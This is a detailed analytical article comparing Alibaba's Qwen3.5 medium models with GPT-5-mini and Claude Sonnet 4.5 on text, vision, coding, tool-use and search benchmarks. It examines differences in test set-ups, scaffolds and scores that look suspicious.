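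Comparing 27B with 35B tests that idea better, because the two are fairly close in total size but differ ninefold in active parameters. 27B scores higher on 20 of the 21 rows and 0.1 points lower on MMLU-Redux. Its lead is small on exam questions (0.8 points on MMLU-Pro, 1.3 on GPQA Diamond and 0.7 on MMMLU) and much larger on AA-LCR (7.6 points), PolyMATH (6.8) and IFBench (6.3).

35B therefore keeps most of 27B's knowledge but does much worse on tasks that involve several documents or a list of exact requirements. LongBench v2 is a partial exception, since 35B is only 1.6 points behind. This pattern explains most of 35B's poorer record against GPT-5-mini. 122B beats GPT-5-mini on IFBench, PolyMATH, MMMLU, INCLUDE, MMLU-Redux and the February HMMT problems, while 35B doesn't, although it is less than half a point short on the last two.

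### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Alibaba gives no text scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic published its own results for two of the same tests in September 2025. The launch announcement shows them in an image, which Kellogg (2025) posted with a transcription in *Bluesky Thread* the same day. Anthropic repeats both figures as text in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card.

| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic's run) | 122B (Alibaba's run) | 27B (Alibaba's run) | 35B (Alibaba's run) |
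|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 83.4 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| MMMLU | 89.1 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 85.2 |

On GPQA Diamond, 122B's lead of 3.2 points is about six questions out of 198, and 35B's lead is less than two questions. Chance could easily produce gaps of that size, so the scores favour the Qwen models only slightly.

MMMLU has nearly 200,000 translated questions, so luck in the choice of questions hardly affects the scores, but how each company ran the test could. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Claude's score is an average of five runs over the 14 languages other than English, with up to 128,000 tokens of reasoning. Alibaba doesn't say whether it included the English originals. If it did, they probably raised the Qwen scores by about half a point, and without them Claude would be further ahead.

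Alibaba and Anthropic both list scores for Claude Opus 4.5, which allows a rough check of how comparable their results are. Both give it 87.0 on GPQA, but on MMMLU Alibaba lists 90.1 and Anthropic 90.8. If Alibaba's set-up lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's MMMLU score by the same 0.7 points, it would still get 88.4, which is 1.7 points ahead of 122B. Even Alibaba's largest Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion parameters, would only about match that, at 88.5. 122B's score is closer to the 86.5 that Anthropic listed for the previous Claude Sonnet 4.

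Artificial Analysis tested both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 122B on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude scored 17.3, according to Design for Online's *Anthropic* (2026), which relays the results, and 122B scored 23.4. The same page lists Claude's MMLU-Pro score as 87.5, slightly above Alibaba's figures for all three Qwen models.

122B does better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on very hard academic questions and probably a little better on graduate science. On general exam knowledge, Claude is at least level in English and ahead in other languages. The claim that the Qwen models beat Claude on knowledge is therefore too broad. Unlike Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience, these tests score a confident wrong answer the same as no answer, so a higher score doesn't mean a model is less likely to invent facts.

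## How did they compare on images, documents and video?

The Qwen models' lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Alibaba's image, document and video tests is fairly secure, but their lead over GPT-5-mini is less certain because OpenAI reports scores for that model up to 9 points higher than Alibaba does. A few of the rivals' scores are also so low that a problem with the answer format may have caused them.

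| Test | Content | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122B | 27B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | college-level questions with images | 79.0 | 79.6 | 83.9 | 82.3 | 81.4 |
| MMMU-Pro | harder version of MMMU | 67.3 | 68.4 | 76.9 | 75.0 | 75.1 |
| MathVision | maths problems with diagrams | 71.9 | 71.1 | 86.2 | 86.0 | 83.9 |
| ZEROBench | very hard visual puzzles | 3 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| VlmsAreBlind | simple lines and shapes | 75.8 | 85.5 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 97.0 |
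| BabyVision | visual puzzles that need little language | 20.9 | 18.6 | 40.2 / 34.5 | 44.6 / 34.8 | 38.4 / 29.6 |
| TIR-Bench | problems that call for processing the image | 24.6 | 27.6 | 53.2 / 42.5 | 59.8 / 42.3 | 55.5 / 38.0 |
| V* | small details in large photographs | 71.7 | 58.6 | 93.2 / 90.1 | 93.7 / 89.0 | 92.7 / 89.5 |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 | turning document pages into text | 77.0 | 85.8 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
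| CharXiv | reasoning about charts in research papers | 68.6 | 67.2 | 77.2 | 79.5 | 77.5 |
| ERQA | spatial questions for robots | 54.0 | 45.0 | 62.0 | 60.5 | 64.8 |
| LingoQA | questions about driving scenes | 62.4 | 12.8 | 80.8 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| RefSpatialBench | pointing to a described place in an image | 9.0 | 2.2 | 69.3 | 67.7 | 63.5 |
| VideoMME, with subtitles | questions about videos | 83.5 | 81.1 | 87.3 | 87.0 | 86.6 |
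| VideoMMMU | learning from instructional videos | 82.5 | 77.6 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 80.4 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | medical exam questions with images | 34.4 | 54.0 | 67.3 | 62.4 | 61.4 |

These scores come from Qwen's model card. Where a Qwen model has two scores, it could run code for the first but not the second.

### Exam questions and puzzles

A model can answer some MMMU questions from the text alone. Anthropic explains that MMMU-Pro leaves those questions out, raises the number of answer options from four to ten, and adds a version in which the question is part of the image. All five models score lower on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU, but GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lose 11 to 12 points and the Qwen models only 6 to 7. 122B's lead over Claude grows from 4.3 points to 8.5. If the Qwen models had relied mainly on shortcuts in the text for their MMMU scores, their lead should have shrunk. The best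 models now score well above all five. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* with 89% as of November 2026.

VlmsAreBlind uses drawings that a person can read at a glance, with questions such as how many times two coloured lines cross. GPT-5-mini gets about a quarter of them wrong, roughly eight times as many as 35B. ZEROBench is far harder. It has only 100 main questions, so 27B's lead over Claude is six questions. It also breaks its problems into easier sub-questions, on which the Qwen models score 34 to 36 and the American models 26 to 27.

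Qwen's card includes a sample problem whose file name, "mathv-1327", suggests that it comes from MathVision. The picture shows four circles centred on the corners of a square. The two big circles touch each other and also the two little ones, and the model has to work out how many times larger the big radius is. Call the radii $R$ and $r$ and the side of the square $s$. The big circles are at opposite corners, so they meet on the diagonal, and each big circle meets a little one on a side:

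$$2R = \sqrt{2}\,s, \qquad R + r = s.$$

Eliminating $s$ gives $R/r = 1+\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.41, which is one of the five options. Another option is 2.5, so estimating from the drawing would be risky. But a model could solve the problem without the drawing, because the wording determines the arrangement. If the big circles were at neighbouring corners, all four circles would have to be the same size. A high score on problems like this therefore partly reflects skill at maths rather than at reading images.

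Alibaba's marking rule for MathVision favoured the rivals, since it kept the better of two runs for each of them. The runs differed in whether the prompt asked for the final answer in a box command that a program can find. Even if the command made no difference, the better of two runs would tend to be a little too high. For two independent runs whose scores vary by chance with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected gain is

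$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56\,\sigma.$$

MathVision has about 3,000 problems, so $\sigma$ is less than one point and the gain is half a point at most. The rule could raise a rival's score much more if the instruction to box answers lowered it. Even so, the Qwen models lead by 12 to 15 points. Alibaba mentions this precaution only for MathVision, though answer formats can cause problems on other tests too.

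On SimpleVQA, Qwen's 122B model scores 61.7, its 35B model 58.3, Claude 57.6, GPT-5-mini 56.8 and Qwen's 27B model 56.0. The three Qwen models rank in order of total parameters rather than active parameters. This fits the idea that models need more parameters to store more facts, but the gaps are so small that it is only weak evidence.

### Running code on an image

"CI" stands for code interpreter, according to Qwen's card for the 397-billion-parameter model. A model divides an image into patches to read it and can easily lose details that cover only a few pixels. With a code interpreter, it can crop and enlarge part of the image, then look at the result. It can also rotate the image, change the contrast or measure a distance.

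The tool matters most on TIR-Bench. Without it, 27B drops from 59.8 to 42.3, which cuts its lead over Claude by more than half, from 32.2 points to 14.7. 35B also loses 17.5 points, and 122B loses 10.7. The three models lose 6 to 10 points on BabyVision and only 3 to 5 on V*, perhaps because they can already find most of the small details in V* without the tool.

Alibaba doesn't say whether the rivals had a code interpreter on these three tests. If they didn't, the second Qwen score is the fair comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would probably have scored higher with one. On FigQA, a test of reading figures from biology papers, Anthropic found that a simple cropping tool raised the model's score from 53.4 to 59.3. The same tool raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 58.8 to 77.1, so the benefit evidently depends on how well a model uses it. A gain of 5.9 points on TIR-Bench would take Claude Sonnet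 4.5 to 33.5, still below the scores of all three Qwen models without a code interpreter.

### Documents, charts and video

The Qwen models do especially well at reading documents. On OmniDocBench 1.5, all three score between 88.9 and 89.8, against 85.8 for Claude and 77.0 for GPT-5-mini. Google's much more expensive Gemini 3 Pro gets 88.5 in Qwen's other model card. The Qwen models also lead on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, where 122B scores 92.1, GPT-5-mini 82.1 and Claude 76.6. On MMLongBench-Doc, a test of answering questions about long documents, the Qwen models lead GPT-5-mini by 9 to 10 points, and Claude has no score.

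27B scored well above 35B in an outside test of multilingual documents, although Alibaba's own document tests suggest the two are about equally good. In *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), 27B scores 0.611 and 35B 0.418. Qwen2.5-VL 32B, a much older model, also beats 35B with 0.482, while 27B's successor, Qwen3.6 27B, scores slightly below 27B at 0.601. The near-tie in Alibaba's figures is therefore not a reliable basis for choosing a model for documents in several languages.

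Qwen's leads are smaller on video. On VideoMME with subtitles, 122B leads GPT-5-mini by 3.8 points and Claude by 6.2. Without subtitles, it leads them by 5.0 and 8.6. Subtitles help the weaker models more, presumably because they supply some of what those models miss in the pictures. VideoMMMU is the only vision test on which GPT-5-mini beats all three Qwen models, and it leads 27B there by only 0.2 points.

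The number of frames each model received could explain part of the difference on video. The sample video question in Qwen's card is how many porcelain jars were found in the niches of a tomb's main chamber, and a model can't answer it if the relevant moment falls between two frames. The software recommended for the Qwen models takes two frames per second by default, or 1,200 for a ten-minute clip, compared with OpenAI's limit of 256 on VideoMMMU. Alibaba doesn't say how many frames any model received in its tests.

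### Scores that look too low

Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 12.8 on LingoQA looks unreliable. In Qwen's other card, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 78.8 on the same test. Opus is a stronger model, but it scores only slightly higher on the other spatial tests for which Alibaba gives scores for both (46.8 against 45.0 on ERQA, 90.6 against 90.0 on CountBench, and 75.7 against 71.8 on EmbSpatialBench). The 66-point gap on LingoQA therefore suggests a fault in the run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have refused to answer many of the questions, or answered in a form that the marking program rejected.

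Both American models do badly on RefSpatialBench, which asks for the coordinates of a place in the image, such as a free spot on a table. Some models give coordinates in pixels, while others use a scale from 0 to 1,000 whatever the size of the image. A model that understands the scene will still miss if the marking program expects another convention. Perhaps for that reason, Alibaba left this test blank for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the other card. Gemini 3 Pro scores 65.5 there, so at least one outside model can do the task in Alibaba's set-up. The low scores could also reflect a real weakness at pointing, but they are weak evidence of whether GPT-5-mini or Claude understands where things are.

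LingoQA and RefSpatialBench have a large effect on any average. Taking the Qwen scores without a code interpreter, 122B leads Claude by an average of 13.6 points over the 36 shared vision tests, but by 10.4 points when these two are excluded. It still beats Claude on 33 of the remaining 34 tests.

GPT-5-mini's medical scores are suspicious too. It gets 34.4 on MedXpertQA-MM, where GPT-5.2 gets 73.3, and 36.3 on PMC-VQA, where GPT-5.2 gets 58.9. On MMMU the same two models are less than 8 points apart. Alibaba's figures for its own older model, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, also changed between the two cards:

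| Medical test | Score in the 397B card | Score in the card for the medium models |
|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 72.5 | 54.7 |
| PMC-VQA | 56.1 | 41.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 47.6 | 47.6 |

Alibaba published these cards eight days apart and doesn't explain the changes. It may have tested a different version of the model or changed how it marked the answers. The scores for what appears to be the same model differ by 15 to 18 points, which is more than 122B's lead over Claude on any of the three tests. The medical results are therefore weak evidence for choosing a Qwen model over either rival.

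### The American companies' own figures

OpenAI published its own results for GPT-5-mini on five of these tests, with reasoning set to high. Four of them are well above Alibaba's.

| Test | GPT-5-mini (Alibaba's figure) | GPT-5-mini (OpenAI's figure) | 122B | 27B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 79.0 | 81.6 | 83.9 | 82.3 | 81.4 |
| MMMU-Pro | 67.3 | 74.1 | 76.9 | 75.0 | 75.1 |
| CharXiv | 68.6 | 75.5 | 77.2 | 79.5 | 77.5 |
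| ERQA | 54.0 | 62.9 | 62.0 | 60.5 | 64.8 |
| VideoMMMU | 82.5 | 82.5 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 80.4 |

With OpenAI's figures, 122B's lead over GPT-5-mini on MMMU-Pro falls from 9.6 points to 2.8, and the leads of 27B and 35B fall to about one point. GPT-5-mini moves ahead of 122B and 27B on ERQA, and slightly ahead of 35B on MMMU. CharXiv is the only one of these benchmarks where any Qwen model still leads by more than three points.

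The likely reason OpenAI's CharXiv score for GPT-5-mini is higher than Alibaba's is that OpenAI let the model run Python. Tools can make a large difference on this test. In Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.7 without tools and 77.4 with an image-cropping tool. Alibaba doesn't mention a code interpreter for CharXiv, so its figure for GPT-5-mini may be the right one to compare with the Qwen scores.

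That doesn't explain the other gaps. Alibaba may have left GPT-5-mini on its default reasoning level, medium. It doesn't seem to have done so on text tests, because its scores for the model on GPQA Diamond and the February HMMT problems are slightly higher than OpenAI's. On ERQA, Alibaba's set-up seems to lower the scores of OpenAI's models. Its other card lists 59.8 for GPT-5.2, which is lower than OpenAI's figure for the smaller and older GPT-5-mini.

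The MMMU-Pro scores Alibaba used for the larger models in its flagship's comparison match those in Anthropic's own comparison: 70.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 81.0 for Gemini 3 Pro and 79.5 for GPT-5.2. The score it used for GPT-5-mini, however, is unusually low.

Alibaba's figures don't understate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same way. On MMMU, Alibaba lists 79.6, while the score in Anthropic's launch announcement, also given in LLM Stats' *MMMUval*, is 77.8. On MMMU-Pro, Anthropic has reported four scores for the model:

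| Set-up | No tools | With an image-cropping tool |
|---|---|---|
| Older prompt and marking | 63.4 | 68.9 |
| Newer prompt and marking | 67.5 | 68.0 |

In the older set-up, the prompt began with an instruction to think step by step, and the marking program used the probability the model gave each option. In the newer one, Anthropic removed that instruction and had another model mark the answers. Those changes alone raised the score without tools by 4.1 points. Alibaba's 68.4 is near the top of Anthropic's range, so an unfairly low score for Claude probably doesn't explain the Qwen models' lead of 6.6 to 8.5 points.

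However, that lead had nearly disappeared by the time Alibaba published it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released a week earlier, scores 74.5 on MMMU-Pro without tools, 0.5 points below 27B and 2.4 below 122B. On CharXiv without tools, it scores 72.4, 5 to 7 points below the Qwen models.

### Outside tests

Roboflow, a computer-vision software company, ran a small test of 67 prompts. Qwen3.5 122B passed 51 and GPT-5-mini passed 49 (*GPT-5 Mini vs Qwen3.5 122B A10B*). Roboflow lists Claude Sonnet 4.5's results only for an older version of the test, but each category has the same number of prompts in both versions, so the prompts are probably the same or similar.

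| Category | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (older version) | 122B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Document understanding | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Object counting | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Object understanding | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Spatial understanding | 17 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 14 of 19 |
| Total | 49 of 67 | 40 of 67 | 51 of 67 |

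The test is too small for the two-prompt difference between 122B and GPT-5-mini to be meaningful. Claude's deficit of 11 prompts is about two standard errors, so it is more likely to be real. GPT-5-mini did better on spatial questions by only three prompts, but this fits OpenAI's higher ERQA figure and is another reason to doubt the Qwen lead in that area. 122B appears to have run without reasoning, since its median response was 7 tokens, compared with 143 for GPT-5-mini including reasoning. It might have done better with reasoning.

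GPT-5-mini also beat Claude in Roboflow's older tests of reading text, with 176 correct answers out of 229 compared with Claude's 154. More than half of that difference comes from number plates, where GPT-5-mini read 28 of 30 correctly and Claude read 16. These results give some independent support to Alibaba's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is relatively weak at vision.

Reasoning doesn't always help with images. *DistortBench* (2026) used 13,500 prompts to test whether models can identify how an image has been distorted. 27B got 61.9% right without reasoning and 58.2% with it. 35B got 56.8%, barely more than the 56.1% of the small Qwen3.5-4B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 51.6%. 27B's 10-point lead over GPT-5.4 is impressive because GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5-mini, but the task is narrow and the test didn't include GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

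The best outside evidence on MMMU-Pro comes from two smaller models in the same family. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) reports 69.2% for Qwen3.5-9B and 65.4% for Qwen3.5-4B. The 9B model's score is slightly above every MMMU-Pro score Anthropic has reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it would be surprising if the medium models did worse. But the 9B model is almost 5 points below OpenAI's figure for GPT-5-mini, so its score doesn't show whether the medium models beat GPT-5-mini.

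## How did they compare on coding, tool use and web search?

In Alibaba's figures, the Qwen models lead GPT-5-mini by wide margins in tool use and web search. They also lead at command-line work, but are about level at repairing software and no better in programming contests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has only two scores in this part of the tables. It is the best of the tested models at operating a desktop computer and by far the worst at locating items on a screen. In coding tests run outside Alibaba, Claude beat Flash and 35B, while 27B nearly matched it on fresh problems.

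| Test | Task | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122B | 27B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real software | 72.0 | – | 72.0 | 72.4 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | command-line tasks | 31.9 | – | 49.4 | 41.6 | 40.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | contest programming | 80.5 | – | 78.9 | 80.7 | 74.6 |
| CodeForces | contest programming (a rating) | 2160 | – | 2100 | 1899 | 2028 |
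| OJBench | contest programming | 40.4 | – | 39.5 | 40.1 | 36.0 |
| FullStackBench, English | many kinds of programming | 30.6 | – | 62.6 | 60.1 | 58.1 |
| FullStackBench, Chinese | many kinds of programming | 35.2 | – | 58.7 | 57.4 | 55.0 |
| BFCL-V4 | calling software functions | 55.5 | – | 72.2 | 68.5 | 67.3 |
| TAU2-Bench | customer service | 69.8 | – | 79.5 | 79.0 | 81.2 |
| VITA-Bench | everyday services | 13.9 | – | 33.6 | 41.9 | 31.9 |
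| DeepPlanning | long plans with constraints | 17.9 | – | 24.1 | 22.6 | 22.8 |
| BrowseComp | finding obscure facts online | 48.1 | – | 63.8 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| BrowseComp-zh | the same in Chinese | 49.5 | – | 69.9 | 62.1 | 69.5 |
| WideSearch | collecting many facts online | 47.2 | – | 60.5 | 61.1 | 57.1 |
| Seal-0 | questions with conflicting search results | 34.2 | – | 44.1 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
| OSWorld-Verified | operating a desktop computer | – | 61.4 | 58.0 | 56.2 | 54.5 |
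| ScreenSpot Pro | locating items on a screen | – | 36.2 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 68.6 |
| AndroidWorld | operating a phone | – | – | 66.4 | 64.2 | 71.1 |

These scores come from the model card by Qwen.

### Repairing software

For each SWE-bench Verified problem, the tester starts a container, an isolated computing environment that holds a project's code from before a bug was fixed. In the simplest set-up, the model's only tool is bash, the standard Linux command line. The model uses it to search, read and edit the code, and sees the output of each command before writing the next. When the model stops, a grading program runs the project's tests on the changed code. The model gets credit only if the tests that exposed the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still pass.

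On Alibaba's figures, 35B solved 14 fewer problems than 122B and GPT-5-mini. The card doesn't name the scaffold.

It has no score for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic reports 77.2, averaged over ten runs with two tools, bash and a file editor. That is about 5 points above 122B and 27B, and 8 above 35B. However, Anthropic's prompt told Claude to use its tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times, and to write its own tests first. Neowin's *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 4.5, claims it's the world's best coding model* gave the score as 82%, but for that figure Claude made several attempts at each problem, Anthropic discarded the changes that broke visible tests, and a scoring model picked one of the rest.

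The choice of scaffold can easily change a model's score by 5 points. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 76.0 with SWE-agent, 74.6 with OpenHands and 68.4 with mini-SWE-agent, which offers only bash. Comparisons are therefore safer between models that ran in the same scaffold. The SWE-bench team keeps a leaderboard on which every model uses mini-SWE-agent. Claude scored 71.4 in its February 2026 run, according to gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026). GPT-5-mini's score on that leaderboard is about 60, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The testing company Vals AI also uses mini-SWE-agent, and its *SWE-bench Verified* includes Flash.

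| Tester | Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5 medium models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | bash and a file editor | 77.2 | – | – |
| Alibaba | not stated | – | 72.0 | 122B 72.0, 27B 72.4, 35B 69.2 |
| SWE-bench team | mini-SWE-agent | 71.4 | about 60 | – |
| Vals AI | mini-SWE-agent | 70.0 | 60.8 | Flash 64.4 |

Alibaba's results put 35B 2.8 points behind GPT-5-mini, while Vals AI's put Flash, the hosted version of 35B, 3.6 points ahead. Vals AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash* reports a margin of error of 2.14 points for Flash's score, so the lead could be due to chance. Vals AI also ran each model on its provider's default settings, which for GPT-5-mini probably meant medium reasoning. More reasoning might have raised its score, though the effect is hard to predict. On SWE-rebench, another coding leaderboard, high reasoning effort nearly doubled gpt-oss-120b's score, but GPT-5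 did slightly worse on high than on medium.

Claude's lead was larger on harder problems. In Vals AI's run, Claude solved 83% of the problems that would take a person less than 15 minutes, while GPT-5-mini and Flash each solved 79%. Of the 42 problems that would take one to four hours, Claude solved 13, GPT-5-mini seven and Flash six.

Vals AI didn't test 122B or 27B. It did test Qwen3.5-Plus, the hosted version of the 397B model, which scored 71.2, about 5 points below Alibaba's figure for the 397B. Flash also scored about 5 points below Alibaba's figure for 35B. If 122B and 27B also scored 5 points lower in this scaffold, they would get about 67, which is 3 points below Claude and 6 above GPT-5-mini. This estimate is rough, but it is probably a better guide than comparing Alibaba's 72.0 with Anthropic's 77.2.

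All of these scores are now far below the best. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.0 in Vals AI's set-up, and Qwen3.8-27B, a later model the same size as 27B, had scored 86.0. Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new models.

### Problems the models hadn't seen

SWE-bench Verified is old enough that its solutions may have entered training data, and it draws on few projects. Willison counted 231 of its 500 problems from Django, a toolkit for building websites. SWE-rebench collects newer problems from more projects. Its February 2026 set has 57 problems from 46 projects, and each model tried each problem five times.

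| Model | Average share solved | Share solved at least once in five tries | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.0% | 69.6% | 2.4 million |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 59.9% | 71.9% | 3.0 million |
| 27B | 58.9% | 64.9% | 2.6 million |
| 35B | 53.7% | 63.2% | 4.8 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33.3% | 47.4% | 1.3 million |

The gap between Claude and 27B is less than one problem. SWE-rebench prints an error of about 0.7 points next to both scores, but that must refer to the variation between repeated runs on the same problems. The error from having only 57 problems is much larger:

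$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{57}} \approx 0.065,$$

or 6.5 points. 35B's deficit of 6.3 points is therefore not conclusive either, although it fits 35B's lower score on SWE-bench Verified. 35B also used almost twice as many tokens as 27B, so it was less efficient as well as less successful.

All these models used the same scaffold, which limited the context to 128,000 tokens, about half of what the Qwen models can normally take. For February, SWE-rebench removed worked examples from the prompt and dropped the 80-step limit. For some tasks, it also began giving models the names and inputs of the functions that the tests call. Without that information, a model could write a working fix and still fail because it had named a function differently.

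SWE-rebench doesn't list 122B. It also has no February score for GPT-5-mini, which it retired from the leaderboard the day it added 35B. Scores on monthly sets this small depend a lot on chance, and the project has since moved to larger ones. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports a batch of 110 tasks from March, April and part of May 2026.

The 27B result is the most encouraging outside evidence for someone choosing an open model to repair software. The test used recent problems and the same scaffold for each model, and 27B, the smallest of the three open models, scored close to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic marketed as the best coding model in the world.

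### Working at the command line

Epoch AI describes a Terminal-Bench task as a folder with an instruction, a container and a test script. In one example, the model has to train a program that classifies Yelp reviews. The file must be smaller than 150 megabytes and reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on reviews the model can't see. Using only typed commands, the model has to find out how the data is stored, convert it, train the classifier and shrink the result if it is too big. The script then checks the file, and one that is too big gets no credit, however accurate the classifier is. According to Snorkel AI, the tests check only the final state of the container, not the steps that led to it.

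122B leads GPT-5-mini by 17.5 points, the largest lead on any coding test apart from FullStackBench. 27B leads by 9.7 points and 35B by 8.6. Version 2 has only 89 tasks, so each score has a standard error of about 5 points. This makes 122B's lead fairly convincing and the other two less so.

The percentages also suggest that Alibaba didn't measure all the scores in the same way. In a single run on 89 tasks, 122B's 49.4 corresponds to 44 tasks solved, 27B's 41.6 to 37 and 35B's 40.5 to 36. GPT-5-mini's 31.9 doesn't match a whole number of tasks (28 would give 31.5 and 29 would give 32.6), so it is probably an average of several runs. The benchmark's public leaderboard generally publishes such averages, and Alibaba may have taken the figure from there. If so, GPT-5-mini may also have used a different agent (the benchmark's term for the scaffold).

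The Qwen models scored lower in Vals AI's run of *Terminal-Bench 2.0* than in Alibaba's. Vals AI tested every model with the same agent, Terminus 2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 37 tasks (41.6%), GPT-5-mini 24 (27.0%) and Flash 22 (24.7%). Flash solved 14 fewer tasks than 35B did in Alibaba's run, where 35B had beaten GPT-5-mini. Qwen3.5-Plus solved 41.6%, compared with the 52.5% that Alibaba reports for the 397B model.

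One possible reason is that Vals AI's set-up for version 2 stops a model after a fixed time rather than a fixed number of turns, so a slow server can make a model fail a task it would otherwise complete. Anthropic averaged its Terminal-Bench runs over several days because the state of the servers affected the scores. Alibaba may also have allowed more time or used an agent that suited its models better, and Flash may differ from 35B in ways that affect the scores.

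Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50% at launch on the original Terminal-Bench, Neowin reported. That score isn't comparable with Alibaba's scores on version 2. On version 2, Unbiased AI Bench lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 42.8, close to Vals AI's result, while gian-cool's *Small coding models on Terminal-Bench 2* puts it at 51.0.

122B's score of 49.4, which The Decoder attributed to Claude, is higher than two of those three figures. But Qwen3.5-Plus dropped about 11 points in Vals AI's run, so 122B might well score below Claude if both used Terminus 2. Design for Online cites a score of 31.1 for 122B from Artificial Analysis, but that is on Terminal-Bench Hard, a separate selection of tasks, so it doesn't settle which model would score higher.

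### Programming contests and the FullStackBench scores

LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests. The model reads a description of the task, the input format and the time limit, then writes a complete program. The grader runs the program on hidden inputs and fails it if any output is wrong. The model has no codebase to search and normally can't test its program, so the benchmark is more like competition maths than like SWE-bench.

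27B and GPT-5-mini are level on it, 122B is slightly behind and 35B trails by 6 points. gpt-oss-120b has the best score in Alibaba's table, 82.7. The three Qwen models and GPT-5-mini rank in the same order on OJBench, except that GPT-5-mini is 0.3 points ahead of 27B.

On CodeForces, however, 27B falls to last place. A rating is easier to interpret as a chance of winning. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a contestant with rating $a$ finishes ahead of one with rating $b$ with probability

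$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(b-a)/400}}.$$

GPT-5-mini would finish ahead of 122B about 59% of the time and ahead of 27B about 82% of the time. Oddly, 27B did much worse here than on the other two contest tests. Alibaba used its own problem set, and one small set could produce such a result by chance.

The two FullStackBench rows look wrong for a different reason. GPT-5-mini scores 30.6 on the English half, about half of gpt-oss-120b's 58.9, and 35.2 on the Chinese half, where gpt-oss-120b gets 60.4. On every other coding test in the table, GPT-5-mini is either close to gpt-oss-120b or well ahead of it. It leads by 10 points on SWE-bench Verified and 13 on Terminal-Bench 2, and the two differ by 2.2 points on LiveCodeBench. Given those results, GPT-5-mini shouldn't fail ordinary programming questions twice as often as it fails SWE-bench Verified's repairs to real projects such as Django.

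A fault in the run is a more likely explanation. The grader has to find the code in the model's response before running it. If GPT-5-mini put its code in an unexpected form, or reached a length limit before it finished, the grader would have counted good answers as failures. If GPT-5-mini would otherwise have matched gpt-oss-120b, it lost about 48% of its correct answers in English and 42% in Chinese to the fault. One badly handled format could easily cause losses that large, but Alibaba published no transcripts that would confirm it.

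The two FullStackBench rows affect the coding comparison a good deal. Of the seven coding rows, 122B and 35B each beat GPT-5-mini on three, two from FullStackBench and one from Terminal-Bench 2. 27B wins five rows, but two of its three wins outside FullStackBench are by less than half a point. Without FullStackBench, Terminal-Bench 2 is the only coding test on which any Qwen model clearly beats GPT-5-mini.

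### Calling functions and serving customers

BFCL-V4, the fourth version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model can turn a request into correct instructions for other software. The model receives descriptions of several functions, which might include one that returns the weather forecast for a given city and date. If the user asks whether to take an umbrella to Oslo tomorrow, the model has to choose that function and supply the right city and date in the right format. A program then checks the call against acceptable answers, or runs it and checks the result. Some requests take several calls in a row, and sometimes the model should not call any function.

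On BFCL-V4, the Qwen models lead GPT-5-mini by 12 to 17 points, but part of that lead may be specific to the test. In Qwen's model card for the 397B model, GPT-5.2 scores 63.1 on BFCL-V4, 9 points below the 122B model, but beats the 122B model by almost 8 points on TAU2-Bench. OpenAI's models seem to do worse with BFCL's format than with tools in general, so TAU2-Bench is probably the better guide to tool use.

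In TAU2-Bench the model works as a customer service agent for a shop, an airline or a phone company. It has a written policy and a set of functions for looking up and changing the company's records. A second language model plays the customer, who may leave out details or ask for something the policy forbids. After the conversation, a program checks the company's records, and the agent fails if they are wrong, even if the conversation was pleasant.

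This method needs a correct answer key, and some airline tasks had faulty ones. For example, a policy might forbid changes to the cheapest tickets but allow upgrades. An agent could then upgrade the ticket and change the flight without breaking any rule. If the key listed a refusal as the correct response, the program would mark that as a failure. The airline part has 50 tasks, so five faulty keys could lower a model's airline score by 10 points, or its overall score by 3.3 points if the three parts are weighted equally.

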